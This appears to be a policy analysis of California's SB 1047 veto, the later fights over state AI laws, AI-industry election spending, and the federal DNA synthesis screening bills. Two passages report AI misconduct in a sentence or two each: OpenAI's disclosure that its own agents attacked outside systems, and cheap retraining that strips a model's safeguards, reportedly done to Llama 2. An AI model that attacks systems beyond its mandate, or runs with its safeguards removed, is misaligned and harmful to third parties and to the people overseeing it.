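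Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. A general AI model has far more uses than a word processor, so its developer can foresee even less. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) compared the bill to making car manufacturers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Midha, a partner at a16z, wanted "zero liability at the model layer".

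Open release makes the difficulty worse, because the developer cannot cut off a suspicious user who has already downloaded the model. If the law holds developers responsible for what strangers do with modified copies, their safest course is to release nothing. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, predicted that developers would respond this way in an August 7 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed out that small companies have advanced models to build on only because larger ones give them away. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up a16z had backed, made a similar argument on behalf of universities in *Fortune*.

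These points make a serious argument against regulating developers. A legal duty works best when it falls on someone who can see the danger and act on it, and once a model has been downloaded, its developer often can't do either. A DNA company sees the sequence and the customer's name before it ships anything, so the same argument could naturally have led to a demand for mandatory DNA screening.

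### What "reasonable care" asked

The word-processor comparison fits the bill poorly. A ransom note is not a critical harm, and developers had to test only for a few catastrophic uses of their models, not foresee every possible one. Wiener pointed out that the largest companies had already promised the White House they would do such testing. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, though Midha said they would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for an attack. Similarly, car manufacturers are liable for defective brakes but not for every crash.

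The critics had a stronger argument about uncertainty. The factors for judging reasonable care were "relevant but not conclusive", and Lofgren was right that nobody had yet agreed on standard tests for these dangers. A developer could have run every test it knew of and still lost in court. Comparing developers with each other would also have set a low standard if the whole industry was careless.

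a16z (2024) replied to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would reach start-ups, because anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to it. Under the final text this was wrong. Only a company that trained a covered model, or retrained one above the bill's separate thresholds for retraining, counted as a developer. a16z also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to retraining a model the bill already covered, and those companies had trained theirs from scratch. As further evidence, a16z cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million. The bill's threshold was the cost of training one model, which is usually much less than everything a company has raised.

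a16z had read the July draft as requiring developers to be able to shut down every covered model, even after other people had downloaded it. Wiener denied this, and the final version limited the duty to models that the developer controlled. But developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm, and Meta had already conceded to NTIA that it could not reliably regain control of released weights. If tests showed that a model could give real help with a weapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to release its weights openly.

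Under the bill, a developer could still have released an open model that added little to what people could already find out. The bill might well have stopped the release of a dangerous one, as its supporters wanted. The two sides disagreed about whether a company should be free to publish such a model and leave the police to deal with anyone who misuses it. The analogies with motors and cars don't help much, because very few products give one buyer the means to kill thousands of people.

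The definition of a modified copy also probably contained a drafting mistake. For copies retrained below the computing threshold, it included only those whose retraining had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap retraining that removes a model's safeguards, which Tristan Harris said his group had done to Llama 2. Developers would still have had to consider such retraining in their tests.

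Wiener simplified too when he told the two investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The final bill allowed penalties for a violation that caused any death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It also let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before anyone was hurt, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach".

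### The letters

Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders, who claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener answered that perjury requires a knowing lie. a16z's chief legal officer objected more persuasively that company officers would have to swear to judgments about very uncertain risks. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. The August amendments removed the threat of prison but kept the statements.

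OpenAI opposed the bill mainly because it was a state bill. In a letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. The argument has some merit, since federal agencies hold most of the classified knowledge about weapons. But a federal law could have pre-empted the bill, and Congress was not close to passing a comparable one. Anthropic accepted that the federal government might be best placed to handle such risks but doubted that Congress would act in time. Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

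Anthropic wrote on the same day that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It disliked several provisions, including the customer checks required of cloud computing companies. The letter is moderately good evidence that Anthropic would accept a binding rule on itself. But the company had first lobbied to soften the bill, expected the burden to be manageable, and did not ask Newsom to sign.

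NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups asked for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Two more trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), also asked for a veto, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns. Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

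On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk, whose AI company the bill would probably have covered, said in late August that California should probably pass it.

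| | Date in 2024 | Demand | Alternative offered | Binding control on DNA or other materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y Combinator** | By July 1 | Opposed the bill | A more "balanced approach" | Unclear |
| **Lofgren** | August 7 | Set the bill aside | Further study | None proposed |
| **a16z** | August 2 | Opposed the bill as drafted | Existing criminal law | None proposed |
| **Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face** | August 8 | Major changes | Duties divided by technical feasibility and effect on users | None proposed |
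| **OpenAI** | August 21 | Opposed the bill | Federal rules | None proposed |
| **NetChoice and seven other groups** | August | Veto | Laws against people who misuse AI | None proposed |
| **Google** | By late August | Raised concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Meta** | By late August | Raised concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Anthropic** | August 21 | None; thought benefits likely outweighed costs | Published safety plans, with incentives to make them work | None proposed |

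### The missing alternative

Thirteen organisations opposed or criticised the bill in the letters from a16z, OpenAI, NetChoice's group, and Mozilla and its two partners. None of them proposed a binding control on DNA or any other material, and neither did Lofgren. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Y Combinator, the Chamber of Commerce, the AI Alliance or the other trade associations proposed one, or whether Ng, LeCun or Li did so elsewhere.

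A letter about an AI bill need not discuss DNA, and leaving it out does not imply opposition to screening. The omission is harder to explain in a16z's case, because Wiener had written that neither firm had said how else to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. a16z replied a month later with a 14-page letter. On weapons, it said that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction. It also said any regulation should minimise bad outcomes without restricting innovation, but did not name a measure that would do so. Midha had been slightly more specific in June, when he called for more investment in defensive AI and better tools for enforcement agencies.

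OpenAI's letter came a little closer to addressing DNA screening. It praised President Biden's 2023 executive order but did not mention the part on screening. It also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported: one to back the federal AI Safety Institute, one to give researchers access to computing, and one to pay for AI education. It did not include a bill to require DNA screening that had been before the House for a year.

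By then the idea of controlling materials was well known. In an April 2024 letter published by Julia Brownley's office (2024), members of Congress had called DNA screening a "critical checkpoint" between a model that supplies information on pathogens and a person who turns that information into a hazard. NTIA had said in its July report that restrictions on physical materials might be warranted. Lofgren cited the report's advice against restricting open weights but left out its remark about materials.

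Some opponents may have offered no other remedy because they did not believe in the danger. NetChoice's group called the weapons harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a general AI model to cause mass casualties. Midha thought the safety concerns were largely science fiction. The absence of past harm is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe, but people who see no problem have no reason to look for another solution. Their view is closer to the hands-off position than to the materials-first one, whose supporters accept that the threat is real but dispute where to stop it. Disbelief does not explain OpenAI's position, because in its letter the company treated the weapons risk as real and asked only that the federal government deal with it.

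SB 1047 contained no screening duty, and its supporters had not asked for one. California's legislature had passed such a duty in 2021, but Newsom vetoed it. Encode Justice, later renamed Encode, co-sponsored the state's successful screening bill in 2026.

### Opponents who wanted screening

At least one prominent opponent of SB 1047 had backed a screening mandate. Anna Eshoo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, introduced the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* in the House on July 18, 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), credits it as the first bill in Congress to propose mandatory screening. On August 15, 2024, Eshoo and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing a state that was trying to act.

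Eshoo's record shows that someone could sincerely want DNA screening and still oppose SB 1047. She proposed the screening mandate seven months before SB 1047 existed, so she can't have invented it to deflect the bill. Her record does not make her a supporter of the materials-first position, however. In December 2023 she and Don Beyer of Virginia introduced a federal bill to make the developers of large models publish information about them, so she seems to have wanted Congress to impose duties on both industries.

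Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, was among SB 1047's earliest critics. He later worked on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for stronger DNA screening. Even so, it is unclear whether he was asking for compulsory screening in 2024. It is also unclear how many of the other Democrats who signed the August letter had supported the April letter on screening.

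### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

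Newsom accepted only some of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, although some opponents had called the danger theoretical. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. When he vetoed the DNA screening bill three years earlier, he had worried about a patchwork of state and federal rules.

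His point about high-risk settings makes sense for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, but much less for weapons, because an attacker would more likely use an ordinary chatbot on an ordinary account. The objection about small models is better, because a model trained only on genetic data might cost far less than $100 million and still be useful for designing a pathogen, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Midha had also expected cheaper models to catch up with the largest ones, but he wrongly concluded that the thresholds would therefore cover more models, when models that needed less computing would have fallen below them.

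Newsom could have used the same point to argue for controls on materials, since DNA screening does not depend on the size of the model a customer used. But his message does not mention DNA, laboratory equipment or any other material. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Newsom asked a group of experts to help write workable safeguards for AI. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* names Fei-Fei Li as one of them.

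## Investors, developers and the state AI laws of 2025–2026

The fight over SB 1047 concerned one bill in one state, but in 2025 legislators across the country introduced more than a thousand AI bills, and the argument shifted to whether states should have the power to regulate AI developers at all. Investors and AI companies spent heavily on both sides. The venture capital firm a16z also published the alternative to model rules that Scott Wiener had requested in 2024, but the proposal did not include controls on DNA or any other weapons material.

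### The campaign to override state laws

President Trump's main budget bill of 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic had opposed the moratorium. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states such as California.

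The administration then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding, and did not itself repeal any state laws.

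The White House also intervened in individual states. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

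Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a weaker one that relies on notifying people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no power to override state laws.

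The White House still needed Congress to make pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law, legally secure. In March it published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in June. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

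Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in SB 1047. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about risks. States could still enforce general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, and protections for children.

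Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan proposed turning the bill's pre-emption clause into a "floor", which would override state laws only if they were less protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After almost two years, the campaign had not produced a federal statute overriding state AI laws.

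### Political money

Much of the money passed through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists its main donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million together, and a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. The network has one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

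*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry pioneered the method in 2024. A group builds up a very large fund, spends it against a few opponents, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Legislators it never attacks may still hesitate to oppose it.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on large AI developers, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39 percent. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future's money alone, since Public First spent nearly twice as much.

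Public First wants stricter rules for AI. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to a connected nonprofit, Public First Action, in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The company barred the group from using either gift to influence an election. That restriction may matter less than it appears, because Public First Action also supports two committees that back candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, and a gift that pays for its policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to The Hill, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

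Meta set up its own committees. It put $65 million into four super PACs and took back $25 million in the summer of 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The company called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Meta and Google also provided most of the money for California Leads, which backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. California Leads says it does not campaign on any particular issue, while Meta's California committee says it wants legislators who are receptive to AI innovation.

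| Network | Main backers | Spending on the 2026 elections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 congressional candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| **Public First** | Amodei and other advocates of AI safety | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
| **California Leads** | Meta and Google | $17 million | Several winners, but some Republicans it backed lost |
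| **Meta's California committee** | Meta | $2.6 million | At least three of five candidates won |

The first two totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the California totals come from the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Federal election filings give lower figures. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count of filings up to October 20, in which Leading the Future spent about $34 million on congressional races and the groups that want stronger safeguards spent $39 million. Late spending may explain part of the gap, and the later totals may also include state races and issue advertising. The filings are also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware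 companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners do not share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Wiener won a seat in Congress.

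The two networks disagree mainly over pre-emption of state laws and how strict the rules on AI models should be. It is unclear whether either spent anything to promote DNA screening. An investor who thought weapons misuse should be stopped at the DNA supplier could have used some of the networks' money to promote a screening mandate.

### What a16z wants instead of model rules

Matt Perault, who leads a16z's work on AI policy, set out the firm's view in January 2025 in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He argues that governments have usually regulated how people use technology. For example, the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but no special regime governs how companies make hammers. He wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, with more training and money if they need it.

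Perault's examples are harms to individual consumers, and he does not discuss weapons of mass destruction. Punishment afterwards can work reasonably well for consumer harms, since a fraudster can go to prison and a victim can recover some money. The hammer comparison, like the motor and car analogies in the SB 1047 debate, is little help with the worst cases. Governments already license explosives and nuclear material before anyone has misused them. Someone who wanted to protect AI developers from regulation could have cited this licensing to argue for controls on dangerous materials.

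a16z's fuller programme appeared in late 2025. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm asks Congress to punish harmful uses, protect children, fund research and infrastructure, and take the lead on regulating model development. It does not oppose every duty on developers. It would accept a national rule making developers of the more powerful models disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and what its licence says. None of these facts would tell a regulator whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

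a16z mentions weapons of mass destruction once in its roadmap, where it suggests that a federal office could test and benchmark what AI contributes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so that policy rests on evidence about marginal risk. This is a reasonable request, and independent government testing would produce better evidence than companies' own reports. But a16z does not say what should follow if the office found that a model gave an amateur serious help with a pathogen. The roadmap contains nothing on DNA synthesis, chemical precursors or laboratory equipment, and the only procurement it covers is government agencies buying AI tools.

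On cyberattacks, a16z argues that AI adds no new risk on balance because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. But it warns in the same passage that AI could let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks, so it is not obvious why the two effects should cancel out. The argument would be even weaker in biology, because defenders can sometimes repair software within hours, while a pathogen can spread for months as researchers use AI to develop a vaccine.

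The other a16z essays concern which level of government should act. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that a patchwork of state laws on AI development would hinder a national strategy to produce competitive products. Courts have read the Constitution to bar states from burdening interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated, so *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* advises states to regulate harmful uses within their borders instead of model development beyond them.

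a16z's case therefore rests on competition, start-ups, the rivalry with China and the division of power between Washington and the states. In these documents the firm makes the regulate-use argument, and nothing in them supports the materials-first position. They do not show that a16z opposes DNA screening. The roadmap was nonetheless the natural place to propose it, since a16z included a section on catastrophic risks to national security.

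The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank involved in the pre-emption debate, comes closer to combining the two causes. It hosts the June 2026 letter calling for compulsory DNA screening, and had also welcomed the White House's pre-emption plan in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). But it described a consensus that Congress should not override state laws without putting a national framework in their place, so these positions do not make it a materials-first organisation.

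### Start-ups and size thresholds

The best argument for the investors' position is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. As Perault points out, a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a new law, while a start-up may have only a dozen employees. If complying with a rule cost any firm $2 million a year, that would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.4 percent for a company earning $500 million. If several states write different rules, the start-up has to pay for each difference. These costs could leave the largest developers with fewer competitors, even when the law was meant to restrain them.

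Legislators have responded by setting size thresholds. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Utah's bill applied its heaviest duties only to companies above the same figure. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. a16z's roadmap exempts less powerful models from disclosure, so the firm accepts that a threshold can protect small developers.

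Thresholds do not completely protect smaller companies. Computing gets cheaper, so a limit fixed at 10^26 operations will reach smaller companies over time. A well-funded start-up might also cross it before earning much revenue. Thresholds also do not address Zoe Lofgren's objection to SB 1047, that small companies depend on the models larger ones give away. That objection applies much more to a power to block releases than to SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents.

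The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also covers problems that the proposed remedy would not fix. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that conflicting state laws might drive small services out of some states. His example was laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep. States could still write such rules for services under a16z's plan, and largely under the FRONTIER Act. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so these are the rules they are most likely to face. Pre-empting state duties on frontier developers would mainly help the companies big enough to be subject to them.

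CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The count shows how active the states were, but it is a poor measure of the burden on model developers because it covers AI laws in general.

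Concern for start-ups cannot explain all the opposition. The White House called Utah's bill unfixable, although the bill would have applied only to developers training very large models. Those developers can most easily afford compliance staff.

### Positions on particular laws

Anthropic has the clearest record of accepting binding rules on itself. It backed SB 53 and says it has supported new transparency laws in several states. In July 2026 it said that transparency alone was not enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block the deployment of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei has also called for compulsory testing by outside auditors, including for biological weapons risks.

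Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). The company says its concern is sincere. Its proposals would spare small developers, which weakens the charge that it is trying to keep start-ups out. But a power to block releases, like the rules Amodei sought in 2023, would affect open-weight rivals most, so the proposals might still help Anthropic commercially.

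OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, changed its position the most. On September 9, 2026, weeks after disclosing that its own agents had attacked outside systems, it asked Congress for mandatory rules on the most advanced models. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds evaluations that models would have to undergo before deployment. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply to a few frontier developers and urged Congress to act before adjourning in December.

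OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including AB 1864 on DNA screening. It acknowledged that it had not previously endorsed some of them and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider. Two of the others, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern independent assessment of AI systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes their limits. Under SB 813, a state agency will write criteria for approving organisations that assess AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must meet independence standards. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

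Newsom signed both bills on the day OpenAI published its endorsement. OpenAI risked little by supporting them at that point, since they were about to become law and neither requires developers to be audited. OpenAI asked Congress for much more but did not name a federal bill. A company can sincerely want national rules before a bill is written, but OpenAI's position will be easier to judge when it has to support or oppose specific clauses.

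| | State laws on AI models | Federal rules it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **a16z** | Says states should regulate uses, not development; its formal positions on the five measures are unclear | Disclosure of basic facts about a model; government testing |
| **Anthropic** | Backed SB 53; unclear on SB 813 and AB 1405, and on whether the "several" state laws it supported include those of New York and Illinois | Compulsory tests, independent evaluation, penalties and a power to block deployment |
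| **OpenAI** | Backed SB 813 and AB 1405; unclear on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Compulsory tests, independent assessment and incident reports |
| **Meta** | Unclear | Unclear |

In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Perault discussed the RAISE Act, the difficulty of choosing a threshold for regulation, and an earlier version of SB 813 that would have given developers some protection from liability if they chose to comply. Meta's election spending suggests that it wants lighter rules, but the spending is not a stated position on any of these laws. Brockman's donations are likewise better evidence of his own preferences than of OpenAI's. Many OpenAI employees objected to the donations after Bores's defeat, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

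### What companies might get in return

Pre-emption gives a developer a reason to support federal regulation that it would otherwise resist. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have taken on federal duties, and states would have lost the power to add new ones in the same three areas. If the federal duties were modest, a company could be better off, because it would no longer face a stricter law from California or New York.

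Critics of the AI industry expect its political money to be used this way. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the election, and compares their methods with those of the oil and drug industries. Not all of that money was for weaker rules, since the estimate includes Anthropic's gifts to a group that opposes pre-emption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. But donors who want to prevent regulation have an advantage, because they need only enough allies to block or weaken a bill in one chamber, while its supporters have to pass it through both and avoid a veto.

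OpenAI said it would support state legislation until Congress acted. It may want strong national rules, expect them to replace the state laws, or both. It is unclear whether the company would accept a federal law that left stricter state laws standing. Every developer asking for national regulation would face that question under Trahan's proposed floor, because they would still have to meet the federal duties but would get much less relief from state laws.

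## The screening bills in Congress, 2023–2026

Members of Congress introduced four main proposals on DNA screening between July 2023 and January 2026, so companies that preferred controls on materials to rules on AI models had legislation to support. Two would have required providers to screen orders. The other two covered voluntary guidance and technical standards, so a company could support them without calling for new requirements. None had become law by mid-November 2026.

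| Bill | Who must screen | What the bill covers | Check on compliance | Penalty | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023)** | Gene synthesis providers | Manufactured genes, under health department rules | A verification system | Unclear | Sent to committees, July 2023 |
| **Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (2023)** | Nobody | Voluntary guidance on double-stranded DNA | None | None | Introduced, July 2023 |
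| **Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (2024 and 2025)** | Nobody | Research and standards for screening tools | None | None | Approved by a House committee, September 2024 |
| **Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (2026)** | Sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines | Listed sequences, and customers' identity and legitimacy | Audits and test orders | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company | Sent to committee, January 2026 |

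### The bills of 2023

Anna Eshoo's Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to issue binding regulations, including screening protocols for providers. Federal agencies and federally funded organisations could have bought only from providers that complied. Franz notes that the bill also called for a system to verify compliance, but it is unclear what penalty a provider would have faced for not complying.

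Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the same bill in the Senate a day after Eshoo. Her version went to the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and his went to the Senate's health committee. Neither bill has any later recorded action. Eshoo's bill had two co-sponsors, both Democrats, in a Republican-controlled House. It lapsed in January 2025, the month she left Congress.

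The other bill of July 2023, from Senators John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Ted Budd of North Carolina, was bipartisan but would have required much less. Hickenlooper's office complained in *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) that the health department had not updated its voluntary guidance since 2010. The bill's text, in BillSponsor's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*, gave the department a year to do so, but providers could still have ignored the guidance.

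The department has since broadened the guidance without the bill. The guidance now covers benchtop machines and, according to ASPR, includes a request that everyone involved in a transfer of dangerous sequences keep records. Hickenlooper and Budd therefore got much of what they wanted, but screening remained voluntary.

### The funding rule and the standards bill

The White House acted before Congress did. Starting April 26, 2025, its 2024 framework was due to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids from providers that followed it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. President Trump's order of May 5 suspended the framework, pending a replacement.

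ARI points out that the order also asked for legislation. The replacement framework came 15 months after the order's deadline, and until then providers could not be sure what the government would expect of them. The 2024 framework had set October 13, 2026 as the date for a stricter standard. Under that standard, companies would look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if the sequences resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

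The House Science Committee took a different approach with the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which it approved on September 11, 2024, six weeks after the bill was introduced, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill lapsed with that Congress, and its supporters introduced a new version in 2025. The new version, according to the text on Congress.wiki, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study how to make screening more accurate and how to secure databases of dangerous sequences. This work would help providers that were unsure what counted as adequate screening, but providers that did not want to screen could ignore the results.

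This is the only one of the four proposals with a recorded committee vote in its favour, and one of the two that would have required nothing of DNA companies. A single vote is weak evidence of what Congress would accept.

### What S. 3741 would require

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026. Each held their party's third-ranking position in the Senate, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). The bill assigns regulation to the Commerce Department instead of the health department, so it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

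Under the U.S. Senate text, Commerce would have a year from enactment to write the regulations and would then have to review them at least every two years. They would apply to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, wherever the seller is based, and to makers and resellers of synthesis machines. The bill mentions resellers only in connection with machines, so it may not cover a middleman who buys DNA from a manufacturer and resells it. It would not cover a company that sold only to foreign customers.

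Providers would screen orders for sequences on a list that the Commerce Department maintains, with priority for those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Officials could add sequences provisionally through a fast procedure, and the public could suggest additions. The bill doesn't set a minimum length for the orders that providers must check, one of the most disputed technical questions. It leaves that decision to the department, which can revise it faster than Congress can amend a law.

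Providers would also have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. They could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from the customer check. Providers would still have to check the sequences of exempt products, since they have to look at a sequence to know that it is harmless. If the result was ambiguous, they could ask the government for help.

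Under the bill, auditors would examine whether providers had checked orders and customers properly, rather than relying on providers' own attestations. They would also test providers at random intervals by posing as buyers or using similar methods. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problems before losing its approved status. Recipients of federal funds could buy only from compliant providers, so a provider that lost its status would also lose its university customers.

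The attorney general could sue a provider that broke the screening rules. A court could order the provider to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Both limits would rise with inflation. The text does not specify whether each unlawful order would count separately. For comparison, a company paying California's maximum penalty of $5,000 a day would take 150 days to reach $750,000. A large supplier would probably worry more about losing its federally funded customers than about the damages.

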